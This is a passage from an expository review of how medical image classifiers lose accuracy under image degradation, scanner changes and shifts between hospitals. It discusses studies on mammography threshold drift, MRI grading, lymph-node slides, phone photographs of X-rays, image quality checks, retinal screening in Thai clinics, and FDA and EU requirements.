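All these tests degrade images without regard to the classifier's weaknesses, whereas an adversarial test searches for changes that exploit them. Xu and Wang compare the two approaches by changing a single pixel in breast ultrasound images. They set one pixel to black to imitate a fault in the device. For the adversarial version, they use the One Pixel Attack, which searches for a one-pixel change that makes the classifier, a ResNet-50, misclassify the image.

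A classifier can pass a test that uses random pixel faults and fail one in which an attacker chooses the pixel. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels. Suppose that turning any one of ten particular pixels black would change the diagnosis. A fault that turns one random pixel black has a 10/50,176 chance, or about 0.02%, of hitting one of those ten, but an attacker who can try every pixel will always find one.

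Probabilistic robustness is a standard between the average and the worst case. It asks whether the classifier is right for at least a chosen share of the possible perturbations δ:

P( f(x + δ) = y ) ≥ 1 − κ

where κ is the failure rate that the user is willing to accept. With κ = 0.1%, the classifier in the example passes for random black pixels, even though it fails against an attacker. If the same fault struck a million images with the same weakness, it would cause about 200 wrong diagnoses. Whether that is acceptable depends on the disease and on who checks the answers.

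Probabilistic robustness also depends on which perturbations the test includes and how likely each one is. A classifier may easily pass a test with random black pixels but fail one with blur. The wrist and prostate studies used hand-picked strengths of blur, so their error rates apply to those strengths and don't estimate how often blur will cause errors in a hospital. That estimate would also require knowing how often each level of blur occurs in the hospital's own images.

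An attacker needs a reason to change the result, such as a payment that depends on the diagnosis, and access to the image before the classifier receives it. A hospital that controls its own image files therefore has more reason to start by testing for blur and poor contrast. A service that accepts images from outside and bases payments on the classifier's output also needs adversarial tests.

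## How accuracy changes between hospitals, scanners and cameras

A classifier that works well at one hospital can make many more errors at another, even if the images there are no worse. One reason is acquisition shift, a difference between the training images and later ones caused by a change in scanner, camera, protocol or specimen preparation. Even a newer scanner that takes sharper pictures can cause it. The patients usually differ as well, which makes it hard to tell how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the images.

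### Several things change at once

A simulated corruption changes one property of an image but not the patient or the diagnosis. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*, tested networks that outline brain tumours in computer-generated MRI scans. They imitated a change of scanning protocol by raising each brightness value to a fixed power. Two tissues that were equally bright remain so under this rule, whereas a real change of protocol can brighten one and darken the other.

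Real images also tend to differ in many ways at once. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage* describes PAD-UFES-20, a collection of skin photographs in which lighting, resolution, background, viewing distance and the phone itself all vary. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes about 40,000 mammography examinations from three manufacturers' machines, with many software versions. It notes that the software version may depend on the examination date because systems receive regular updates. Comparing two versions can therefore also mean comparing women screened in different years.

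Hospitals with different equipment often treat different patients too. A specialist centre may have both the newest scanner and the patients with the most advanced disease. Large tumours are easier to find, so a classifier could be more accurate there even if the scanner made no difference.

Differences in how common a disease is also change some measures of accuracy, even when image quality is the same. Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity everywhere. In a clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 180 of them and 80 healthy people, so 69% of flagged patients are ill. In a screening programme where 20 of 1,000 people have the disease, it flags 18 of them and 98 healthy people, so 16% of those flagged are ill.

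Patients at a new clinic may also have diseases that the training images did not include, a problem that better photographs would not solve. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2021), Young, Fernandez and colleagues trained networks to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. They then tested one network on actinic and seborrhoeic keratoses, which are other kinds of skin growth. Its confidence that these were melanomas was similar to its confidence for real melanomas.

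### How a shift in scores leads to missed disease

A clinic usually chooses its threshold once, using images from its existing equipment. The invented scores below show what can happen when a new scanner lowers every patient's score by 0.20.

| Patients | Scores on the old scanner | Scores on the new scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Five with cancer | 0.92, 0.81, 0.69, 0.58, 0.44 | 0.72, 0.61, 0.49, 0.38, 0.24 |
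| Five without cancer | 0.62, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.42, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the classifier flags four of the five cancers and one healthy patient on the old scanner. On the new scanner, it flags two cancers and no healthy patients, so sensitivity falls from 80% to 40% and specificity rises from 80% to 100%.

The classifier ranks the patients in the same order on both scanners. The patient with cancer has the higher score in 23 of the 25 possible pairs of one patient with cancer and one without, so the AUC is 0.92 on both scanners. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 restores the original sensitivity and specificity.

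### Mammography after a change of scanner

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, trained a ResNet-50 to detect breast cancer in mammograms. They set its threshold at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity on images from a Hologic scanner in the United Kingdom. They then tested it on images from three other manufacturers' scanners, with about 4,000 women for each manufacturer. The AUC stayed similar on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed substantially.

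Their correction replaces each new score with the score that had the same rank on the original scanner:

s′ = F_old⁻¹( F_new(s) )

Here F_new(s) is the share of scores on the new scanner that are at or below s, and F_old⁻¹ gives the score on the old scanner that has the same share at or below it. In the invented example, 60% of the new scores are at or below 0.38, and 60% of the old scores are at or below 0.58. The patient with cancer who scored 0.38 therefore gets a corrected score of 0.58, which is above the threshold again.

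The correction needs no diagnoses, which is useful because biopsy results arrive long after the images. In these tests, images of 250 women from the new scanner were enough to restore the balance. Unlike test-time adaptation, which changes values inside the network, this method changes only the final scores. It ranks patients in the same order as before, so it can't change the AUC.

Youden's index adds sensitivity and specificity and subtracts one, so it is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a useless one:

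| Scanner | Country | Youden's index before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | United Kingdom | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE | United Kingdom | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The correction more than doubled the index on the IMS Giotto scanner but hardly changed it on the other two. Restoring the balance between sensitivity and specificity doesn't necessarily raise the index, because a classifier with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity has the same index as one with 80% for both. But the correction does return the clinic to the trade-off it chose, which matters to patients because the first classifier misses 30% of cancers and the second misses 20%.

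All the images from the IMS Giotto scanner came from Hungary, so patients and local practice, as well as the scanner, may have contributed to the large loss on it. Disease frequency is an unlikely explanation, since 1.8% of the Hungarian images showed cancer, about the same as on the Siemens and GE scanners.

Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a software update by sharpening images from the original scanner. The balance between sensitivity and specificity changed suddenly, even though sharpening does not normally count as a degradation. The correction, which used only images from the preceding two weeks, soon restored the balance.

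The method assumes that disease is about equally common before and after the change. Suppose the threshold flags 100 of every 1,000 women on the old scanner, and the classifier moves to a clinic where 200 of every 1,000 have cancer. The correction makes the new scores match the old distribution, so the threshold still flags 100 of every 1,000 women and misses at least 100 cancers. Roschewitz and colleagues warn against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unknown. If the new frequency of disease is known, they suggest changing the mix of the original cases to match it. The method also can't help if the classifier is worse at ranking the new images by how likely they are to show disease.

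### Resetting the threshold in live screening

The problem appeared in practice when Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's mammography system at 12 London screening sites (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). The system processed new mammograms from 9,266 women, but its results did not affect their care. The researchers had set its thresholds with data from around 2016, and the live test began in late 2023.

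After about two weeks, the system was recalling far more women for further tests than the first human reader was. Kelly and colleagues then raised the thresholds:

| Screening service | System, first threshold (%) | First reader, same period (%) | System, new threshold (%) | First reader, same period (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| Service 2 | 12.3 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |

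The target was a recall rate no more than 2 points above the first reader's. Service 1 met it, but service 2's rate was still more than 5 points above. The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the live test and a comparable analysis of older mammograms, so the system still ranked the images about as well as before.

Scanners probably explain part of the increase. In the older mammograms, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the newer Hologic Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on the older Lorad Selenia. That is an increase of about 73%, although Kelly and colleagues later describe it as a doubling. The two machines also imaged different women. In the live test, the human readers had become more selective since 2016 and the mix of cases had changed, so the study can't show how much of the increase came from the scanner.

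Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate because it is available quickly. Sensitivity takes much longer to measure, since the whole live test included only 73 cancers found at screening. With half that number, a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A threshold that restores the normal recall rate may therefore miss more cancers than expected for some time before anyone can detect the extra misses.

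### Brain scans from different clinics

MRI scanners differ in magnetic field strength and settings, which can change how bright one tissue appears relative to another. In *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data*, Mårtensson, Ferreira and colleagues (2019) studied a network that grades the shrinkage of the hippocampus and nearby regions from 0 to 4, a scale doctors use to assess dementia. They collected 3,117 scans. One experienced radiologist graded those used to measure accuracy, so differences between radiologists can't explain the results.

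They measured agreement with weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average difference in grades) / (average difference expected by chance)

A disagreement of two grades counts twice as much as a disagreement of one. If the network and the radiologist differ by 0.3 grades on average and would differ by 1.0 by chance, κ is 0.7. Two radiologists typically agree with a κ of 0.6 to 0.8.

Mårtensson and colleagues first trained the network only on scans from ADNI, a large Alzheimer's research project whose sites adjust their scanners to give similar images. They then replaced some of these with scans from other sources. They kept the total at 1,568 and the distribution of grades the same, so any improvement had to come from greater variety, not more data.

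| Test scans | Trained on ADNI only | ADNI and one Swedish clinic | ADNI and all other available sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI, unseen patients | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Clinic 1 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Clinic 2 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Neither test clinic contributed training scans, and each used a single scanner. The network trained on ADNI did almost as well at clinic 2 as on ADNI's own patients, but much worse at clinic 1, where tissue contrast was visibly different. A developer who tested only at clinic 2 would have concluded that the network was ready for new hospitals.

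At clinic 1 the network's grades were systematically too low, like the scores in the invented example. Varied training reduced the mean squared error there from 0.75 to 0.36. The scans therefore still contained much of the information the network needed, and most of the original error came from unfamiliar contrast. The remaining gap could be due to image quality, the patients or incomplete training.

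Mårtensson and colleagues also checked whether unfamiliar diseases were responsible. In scans from several European clinics, the network trained on ADNI agreed less well with the radiologist on patients with Alzheimer's disease (κ = 0.51) than on those with dementia with Lewy bodies (0.63) or Parkinson's disease with dementia (0.69). Unfamiliarity with the disease should have produced the opposite pattern. However, the Alzheimer's patients had more severe shrinkage, which the network tended to underestimate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the diagnosis.

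A smaller experiment removed differences between patients by scanning the same twelve people, nine of them with multiple sclerosis, twice on each of three Siemens scanners in a single day. Their brains could not have changed noticeably in that time, so differences between the grades came from the scanning. The grades were mostly consistent, although one scanner with a stronger magnetic field gave different results for some people. The scanners came from one manufacturer and used similar protocols, so the test probably understates the variation between hospitals.

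No radiologist graded these 72 scans, so the experiment measures only consistency, and a network can be consistent by giving the same wrong grade on every scanner. The network with varied training was more accurate at clinic 1 than the network trained only on ADNI, but its grades were less consistent for many of the twelve people.

### Lymph-node slides from five hospitals

The colours of stained tissue vary between laboratories. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of test sets for distribution shift, includes about 450,000 small image patches from 50 slides of lymph nodes, with ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. The task is to decide whether the centre of a patch contains breast cancer that has spread. Half of the patches in each set contain it, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

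A DenseNet-121 trained on patches from three hospitals was 93.2% accurate on other patches from those hospitals, 84.9% at a fourth hospital and 70.3% at a fifth. The first figure is probably too high for new patients, because those test patches came from the same slides as the training patches and could overlap with them at the edges. The fifth hospital was chosen because its patches looked the most different, so it is not typical.

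*WILDS* tested whether accuracy dropped because the fifth hospital's slides were harder to classify. It moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine, where accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The test slides were the same both times, so their difficulty can't explain the 12-point improvement. Differences in stain probably account for much of it, because earlier work identified stain as the main source of variation in this collection. But the added slide also contained tissue from one of the hospital's patients and came from its scanner, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of stain.

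Three training methods meant to make a network less dependent on the hospital reached 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4% accuracy at the fifth hospital, all below the 70.3% reached with ordinary training. Results also varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting values, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The runs that did best at the fourth hospital were not reliably the best at the fifth.

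The size of the loss depends heavily on the network and how it is trained. When Roschewitz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the same three hospitals, Youden's index at the fifth hospital was 0.859 before correction. With equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 93%, far above the 70.3% in *WILDS*. The 23-point loss therefore applies to one way of training a DenseNet-121, and is a poor estimate of how much accuracy is lost between hospitals in general.

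### Phone photographs of chest X-rays

Clinics without a direct digital connection may photograph an X-ray with a phone and send the picture. The photograph can add glare, blur, uneven lighting and a tilted view at once. *CheXphoto* (2020) provides a dataset for this situation. Its training set contains real and simulated photographs of 10,507 chest X-rays from 3,000 patients, and it has separate validation and test sets. The photographs cover different lighting and locations.

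One validation set includes photographs of X-rays on a monitor. According to *Image Projective Transformation Rectification with Synthetic Data for Smartphone-captured Chest X-ray Photos* (2022), these 234 photographs show exactly the same X-rays as the digital validation set of CheXpert, the larger collection they came from. Researchers can therefore compare a classifier's answers for the same X-ray, with the same label, before and after it was photographed.

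Suppose a classifier is tested for one finding on the digital and photographed versions of the 234 X-rays. It is correct on both versions of 190 X-rays, on only the digital version of 24, on only the photograph of 8, and on neither version of 12. Its accuracy is therefore 91.5% on the digital files and 84.6% on the photographs. The patients are the same in both sets, so the difference of almost 7 points comes from photography.

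*CheXphoto* also includes photographs of X-ray films, which are closer to what a clinic without digital equipment would send. The films came from sources other than CheXpert, so comparing results on these photographs with results on CheXpert would mix the effect of photography with differences in patients, labels and the original X-rays.

A paired comparison can also help identify which kind of distortion in the photograph causes errors. When a phone is held at an angle, the rectangular X-ray appears as an irregular four-sided shape. Software can straighten it without removing glare or blur, so any improvement in accuracy after straightening shows how much of the loss came from the angle.

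### Repeated photographs of the same skin lesion

Doctors often photograph a skin lesion several times, from different angles and at different magnifications. Young and colleagues used such photographs to test a network that had matched dermatologists in standard comparisons. Of 79 lesions with repeated photographs from a remote dermatology service for US veterans, 24 (30%) had at least one photograph that the network scored above the threshold for melanoma and at least one that it scored below.

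The photographs showed the same lesion on the same patient, so the disagreement came from how the doctor took them. The classifier may have had different evidence to work with, because a close-up can show details that a distant view doesn't. The share of lesions with inconsistent answers also depends on how many photographs each lesion has, since every extra photograph is another chance for a different answer.

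Young and colleagues also rotated and flipped single photographs and changed their brightness and contrast. In the same collection, these edits produced inconsistent answers for 16 of 101 lesions. Across all their test sets, the edits led to wrong answers for 6.5% to 22% of lesions. Most changes in the network's score were small, with a median of 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the decision threshold for the veterans' photographs was 0.209, so a typical change could raise a lesion's score from 0.200 to 0.214 and reverse the decision.

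Averaging the scores over several edited copies did not improve the AUC. The network was 77.2% accurate on the veterans' photographs and 90.7% accurate on the images used to adjust it. This gap also reflects differences in patients and lesions, so only the repeated and edited photographs provide clear evidence about the effect of image capture.

### Traces of the hospital in the image

A network can sometimes recognise where an image came from and use that as a clue to the diagnosis. Mårtensson and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in which a network accurately identified the hospital where a chest X-ray was taken. The hospitals had different rates of pneumonia, so the network could have used the hospital's identity to help predict the disease.

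Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 300 patients at the first and 50 at the second have pneumonia. A program that ignores the lungs and gives every patient at the first hospital the same score, and every patient at the second the same lower score, has an AUC of 0.72 on the combined images. Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital gives 0.5, which shows that the program is no better than guessing at detecting pneumonia.

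Such traces could have wider effects in medical foundation models, which are large networks trained once on many clinical images and reused for different diagnostic tasks. If a model's embeddings identify the hospital, every classifier built on them receives that information. Ramos and colleagues found traces of cameras and compression in the embeddings of networks for ordinary photographs. Those findings and the chest X-ray result are good reasons to test pathology foundation models for traces of stain and scanner, but they aren't evidence about any particular pathology model.

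A classifier may ignore traces of the hospital in a foundation model's embeddings, so finding them doesn't prove that diagnosis suffers. To test this directly, researchers could train two classifiers on embeddings from the same model. In the first classifier's training data, most tumour slides would come from hospital A and most normal slides from hospital B. In the second's, each hospital would supply half of each type. If the first classifier does much worse than the second on tumour slides from B and normal slides from A, it has relied on the hospital.

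### Separating image quality from other causes

The clearest way to measure a scanner's effect is to scan the same specimen on two devices. Suppose a classifier is 93% accurate on hospital X's slides with X's own scanner, 87% accurate on the same slides with hospital Y's scanner, and 75% accurate on Y's slides with Y's scanner. The scanner accounts for 6 points of the 18-point difference. The other 12 come from differences in staining, tissue preparation, patients or the difficulty of the cases. To isolate the effect of staining, two laboratories could each stain one of two neighbouring slices of the same tissue, then scan both on one device.

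Even the 6-point drop may not be due to lower image quality, because the second scanner's images may be just as detailed but unfamiliar to the classifier. As with simulated corruptions, training on some of these images can show how much of the loss is recoverable. Mårtensson and colleagues report that a 2018 system for eye scans performed poorly on images from a new device, but adapted after only the part that outlines the tissue was retrained on a much smaller set of new scans, so the new images evidently still contained the necessary information.

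Repeated imaging is harder to justify for mammograms and other X-rays, because each extra exposure adds radiation. Researchers can instead process the same raw exposure with two software versions, which isolates the effect of the software but not the detector. To compare detectors without a second exposure, they have to use different patients and match them as closely as possible on age, breast density and type of cancer. Some differences between the groups will remain, so the result is weaker evidence about the detector than repeated imaging of the same patients.

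## Deciding whether a clinical image is good enough for the classifier

A clinic can avoid some classifier errors by rejecting ungradable images, those too poor to support a diagnosis. To identify them, it can score each image's quality with a separate program, use the classifier's own confidence, or have a member of staff look at the image. All these checks also reject some images that the classifier would have got right, and a rejected image means a retake, a referral or a patient who goes home without an answer.

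### Quality for people and quality for machines

PSNR and SSIM need the undamaged original, but other metrics score an image without it. Many of these are trained on human ratings, which may be a poor guide to how useful an image is to a classifier.

Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, measured the difference. They made 250 damaged versions of each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using ten kinds of damage, and ran 40 classifiers on them. They defined an image's quality by the classifiers' answers:

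consistency = Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[ fᵢ(x′) = fᵢ(x) ]

accuracy = Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[ fᵢ(x′) = y ]

Here fᵢ(x) and fᵢ(x′) are classifier i's answers for the original and damaged pictures, and y is the correct label. The weights wᵢ add up to one and depend on how well each classifier performs on a standard test. If three of four equally weighted classifiers keep their original answer and two of the four are right, consistency is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.5. The combined score is the average of consistency and accuracy. The table shows how closely several quality programs' rankings of the images matched the ranking by combined score.

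| Quality program | Basis | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Pixel error | 0.24 |
| HyperIQA | Human ratings | 0.25 |
| SSIM | Local structure | 0.30 |
| MANIQA | Human ratings | 0.34 |
| DISTS | Similarity as people judge it | 0.39 |
| Small vision transformer | Classifiers' answers | 0.60 |
| RA-MIQA | Classifiers' answers | 0.70 |

The last two programs had an advantage because they were trained with the same kinds of damage and the same classifiers used in the test, though on different photographs. The combined score also depends on how hard the original photograph was to classify, which PSNR and SSIM don't measure. Even so, the gap is large enough that human ratings are a doubtful basis for rejecting images.

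Wang, Zhang and Lin also found that performance fell quickly when the damage was concentrated on the object and more gradually when it was on the background. A score for the whole picture can miss such local damage. For example, PSNR barely changes when an X-ray loses a fracture line. Such a score can also be too low for a usable image, since a scan with an ugly colour cast may still be fit for use.

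Classifiers mostly agree on which images are difficult. When Wang, Zhang and Lin repeatedly split the classifiers at random into a large and a small group, the two groups' combined scores had an average rank correlation of 0.91. One quality program might therefore serve several classifiers. But these classifiers all worked on everyday photographs, so a hospital would need to check that the images the program scores low are the ones its own classifier gets wrong.

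### The classifier's own confidence

Rejecting images on which the classifier has low confidence needs no extra program, but it works only if confidence falls when the classifier becomes less accurate. The expected calibration error (ECE) tests this by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a classifier gives half its answers with a confidence of 0.95 and half with 0.75. If 94% and 76% of them are right on clear images, the ECE is 0.01. If the confidence values stay the same on blurred images but only 80% and 60% of the answers are right, the ECE is 0.15.

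*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of estimating confidence on corrupted images, including ImageNet-C. Calibration got worse with every method as the corruption became more severe, and good calibration on clean images did not guarantee good calibration on corrupted ones.

One of these methods, temperature scaling, divides the raw class scores by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 2, raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 give a top probability of 0.63 instead of 0.84. Engineers choose T using clear images. A value that corrects slight overconfidence on those images is too small for blurred images, where the overconfidence is greater. Ovadia and colleagues got better results on corrupted images by averaging the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting values. If one network gives disease a probability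 of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3, their disagreement produces a less confident average of 0.6.

Confidence can still be useful for rejection when it is poorly calibrated. If wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones, the clinic can reject them by choosing a different cut-off. No cut-off works if both have the same confidence. This can easily happen when blur erases a small lesion, because the image then looks like a healthy eye and the classifier may confidently label it healthy.

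A classifier's confidence can also be low because the disease is borderline, even when the image is sharp. A new photograph won't help that patient, who needs a specialist. A separate quality score can help staff decide whether to retake the image or refer the patient.

### Medical multimodal models on degraded images

Vision-language models also lose accuracy when the quality of medical images drops. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 of these models on seven kinds of images, including X-rays, MRI scans and microscope slides. Three radiologists helped set two strengths for each type of degradation, a mild one that leaves the diagnostic features intact and a severe one that makes diagnosis difficult but still possible. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions for six of the models.

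| Model | Clean (%) | Mild (%) | Severe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 (78B) | 74.0 | 72.5 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4 | 69.9 | 65.2 |
| GPT-5 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.3 |
| Hulu-Med (14B), medical | 70.0 | 70.2 | 65.4 |
| Lingshu (7B), medical | 69.7 | 67.5 | 61.3 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 61.0 | 58.9 | 52.5 |

Across all 40 models, accuracy was 3.1 to 8.6 points lower on severely degraded images than on clean ones. These losses are too small to call a collapse, as Liu and colleagues do. They also describe a "cliff effect", because accuracy fell much more between mild and severe degradation than between clean and mild. Two levels of degradation are too few to show a cliff, since the radiologists' severe setting may be a much larger step than their mild one. Models built for medicine were no more robust than general ones.

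Averaged over both strengths of damage, accuracy fell by 5.4 points with artefacts, 3.2 with noise and 2.0 with changes in brightness and contrast. Most of the artefacts were specific to medical scanners, such as the streaks in a CT scan made from too few viewing angles. The 4.6-point loss for "motion interference" is misleading, because about 91% of the images in that group were only rotated.

To measure confidence, Liu and colleagues asked each model the same question ten times and calculated how consistent its answers were:

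C = 1 − H / log K

where H is the entropy of the answers and K is the number of choices. With four choices, C is 1 if all ten answers are the same and 0.64 if eight are A and two are B. They then subtracted accuracy from the average C. The difference was positive for every model and grew with severity, so the models' answers did not become inconsistent enough to match their loss of accuracy.

This is useful evidence that asking a model again is a weak check on a degraded image, because the model may repeat a wrong answer. It is weaker evidence of overconfidence in the usual sense, because C is not the probability of being right. A model that chooses the correct answer in eight of ten attempts gets a C of only 0.64. The difference can also grow if accuracy falls while C stays the same.

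Liu and colleagues simulated the degradations, but they also compared the models on 2,000 questions about real degraded images, and the ranking stayed almost the same. This supports using the test to choose between models, but it doesn't show that real degradation reduces performance by the same amount as simulated degradation. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Asking a model to rate the image

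A hospital could also use a multimodal model to check whether an image is good enough. In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) had 16 models with freely available weights rate medical images from 1 to 5, using both clean images and versions with seven types of corruption, each at five severities.

Pixelation lowered the average rating by 20.6%, while changes in brightness lowered it by only 0.8%. This may be reasonable, because pixelation destroys fine detail that a change in brightness may preserve. But some ratings rose when the image got worse. Impulse noise raised one model's ratings of mammograms by 31%, perhaps because the specks looked like the calcium deposits that doctors search for. A quality check with this fault would accept the noisy mammograms most likely to mislead a classifier that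 makes the same mistake.

The models' average ratings for clean images also varied, from 1.5 to 4.0, so a rule such as "reject anything below 3" would reject most clean images with one model and few with another.

Irrelevant text also changed the ratings. Ouaari and colleagues kept the image the same and added a sentence about its source to the request. Saying that the image came from a world-class institution raised the average rating by 17%, and saying that it came from an old device lowered it by 15%. Old devices may well produce worse images, but a quality check should judge the image itself. A hospital that uses such a model should therefore leave the image's source out of the request.

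The study did not test whether low ratings predicted wrong diagnoses. Even a model whose ratings fall steadily as image degradation gets worse could be poor at predicting which images a particular classifier will get wrong.

### Ungradable eye scans in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if doctors don't find it early. Thailand had only roughly 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. In its screening programme, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, so results took time.

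In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied eleven clinics that used a Google system that could give a result during the visit, observing the work and interviewing nurses. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as ungradable. Poor lighting was one cause, as NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* also reports. Pupils widen in the dark, which lets the camera photograph more of the retina, but most of the clinics had no screening room that staff could darken.

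A patient with an ungradable image had to see a specialist at another site, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. That could mean a long journey and another day off work. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they expected the trip to cause needless hardship. A slow internet connection added to the delay because each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

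One nurse told the researchers that she could read some blurred images that the system refused. She may have been right, since a person can sometimes recognise disease in a picture that a classifier handles badly. But Beede and colleagues also found that nurses varied in their ability to assess eye photographs, so letting them overrule every rejection would also have been risky. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the researchers instead changed the procedure so that a specialist reviewed an ungradable image before the patient had to travel.

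*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a larger trial in Thailand, which included 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. Regional specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The system was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatened sight. Of all patients, 31.5% were referred, but this figure combines referrals for retinal disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it doesn't show how many people travelled only because of a bad photograph.

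### The quality check in an autonomous system

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy without a doctor interpreting the images. Its software checks the quality of the photographs while the patient is still at the camera. If it is too low, the operator retakes them, using eye drops to widen the pupils if necessary. If the images are still unusable, the patient needs to go elsewhere.

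*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The system gave a result for 96.1% of the patients in the analysis, which is evidence that retakes and eye drops can prevent many rejections. However, trial staff follow a strict procedure that a busy clinic may not.

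Who takes the photograph also seems to matter. MDedge reports that 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. The specialist clinics used a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. The patients may also have differed, so training may not explain the whole gap.

### When rejecting poor images helps

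An invented example shows how the benefit depends on what happens after rejection. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease. A fifth of all images are poor, and poor images are equally common among sick and healthy patients, so 80 sick patients have clear images and 20 have poor ones. The classifier's sensitivity is 90% on clear images and 60% on poor ones. If it classifies everything, it misses

80 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.40 = 8 + 8 = 16

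Now suppose the clinic refers everyone with a poor image to a specialist, and a share a of them attend. The number missed is

8 + 20 × (1 − a)

Rejecting the poor images leads to fewer than 16 missed cases only if attendance, a, is greater than 0.6. The clinic misses 8 cases at full attendance and 22 at 30% attendance, which is worse than using the poor images. The break-even attendance equals the classifier's sensitivity on poor images, so the clinic needs higher attendance to justify rejecting them if the classifier detects more of the cases in them.

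The calculation assumes that the quality check identifies every poor image correctly, that specialists find every case among those who attend, and that everyone the classifier flags attends. The last assumption is unrealistic. If only 80% of flagged patients attend, the classifier leads to a diagnosis for 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of sick patients with poor images. Rejecting poor images then helps if more than 48% of patients attend after a rejection. However, people may take "the photograph was unclear" less seriously than "the test found signs of disease", so the two attendance rates could differ considerably.

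Poor images may also come from sicker patients. Cataracts cloud the view of the retina, and frail people may find it hard to keep still. The table compares the original example with one in which 40 of the 100 sick patients have poor images.

| Policy | Missed, 20 sick patients with poor images | Missed, 40 sick patients with poor images |
|---|---|---|
| Classify every image | 16 | 22 |
| Refer, 90% attend | 10 | 10 |
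| Refer, 60% attend | 16 | 22 |
| Refer, 30% attend | 22 | 34 |

The break-even point is still 60%, but the policy now saves or loses twice as many cases. The break-even point would change if severe disease were easier to detect in a poor image, or if sicker patients found it harder to travel.

Referral also burdens healthy people. In the original example, 180 patients with poor images have no disease. If the classifier's specificity on poor images is 90%, it would refer 18 of them to a specialist anyway, so rejecting their images adds 162 unnecessary referrals. If every referred patient attends, that is about 20 unnecessary referrals for each additional case found.

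Rejecting poor images can reduce missed diagnoses even when fewer than 60% of patients attend their referral, if the clinic retakes the images during the same visit. Suppose 70% of retakes succeed and only half of the remaining patients attend. Of the 20 sick patients with poor images, 14 then have clear ones, and the classifier misses 1.4 of these patients on average. Three of the other six go undiagnosed because they don't attend. Including sick patients whose first images were clear, the total missed is 12.4, compared with 18 if the clinic refers everyone with a poor image without a retake, at the same attendance rate.

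### What regulators ask for

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it created a category called retinal diagnostic software, with conditions set out in US regulations. Manufacturers must specify the minimum camera hardware and describe how the camera is expected to affect performance. Their clinical data must show how much results vary with the operator and the camera. They must also provide training in taking good images and warn users about factors that reduce image quality.

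The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices more generally, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends testing on data that represent the intended patients and conditions of use, with results for relevant subgroups, clinical sites and imaging equipment. It also discusses monitoring after release. Unlike the retinal software conditions, FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers. Under separate guidance, a manufacturer can seek approval in advance for specified changes, such as making the software work with another scanner.

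Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and their instructions for use must state the level of accuracy. An AI medical device generally counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in their surroundings, which would reasonably include a badly taken image. The article covers adversarial perturbations separately, under cybersecurity.

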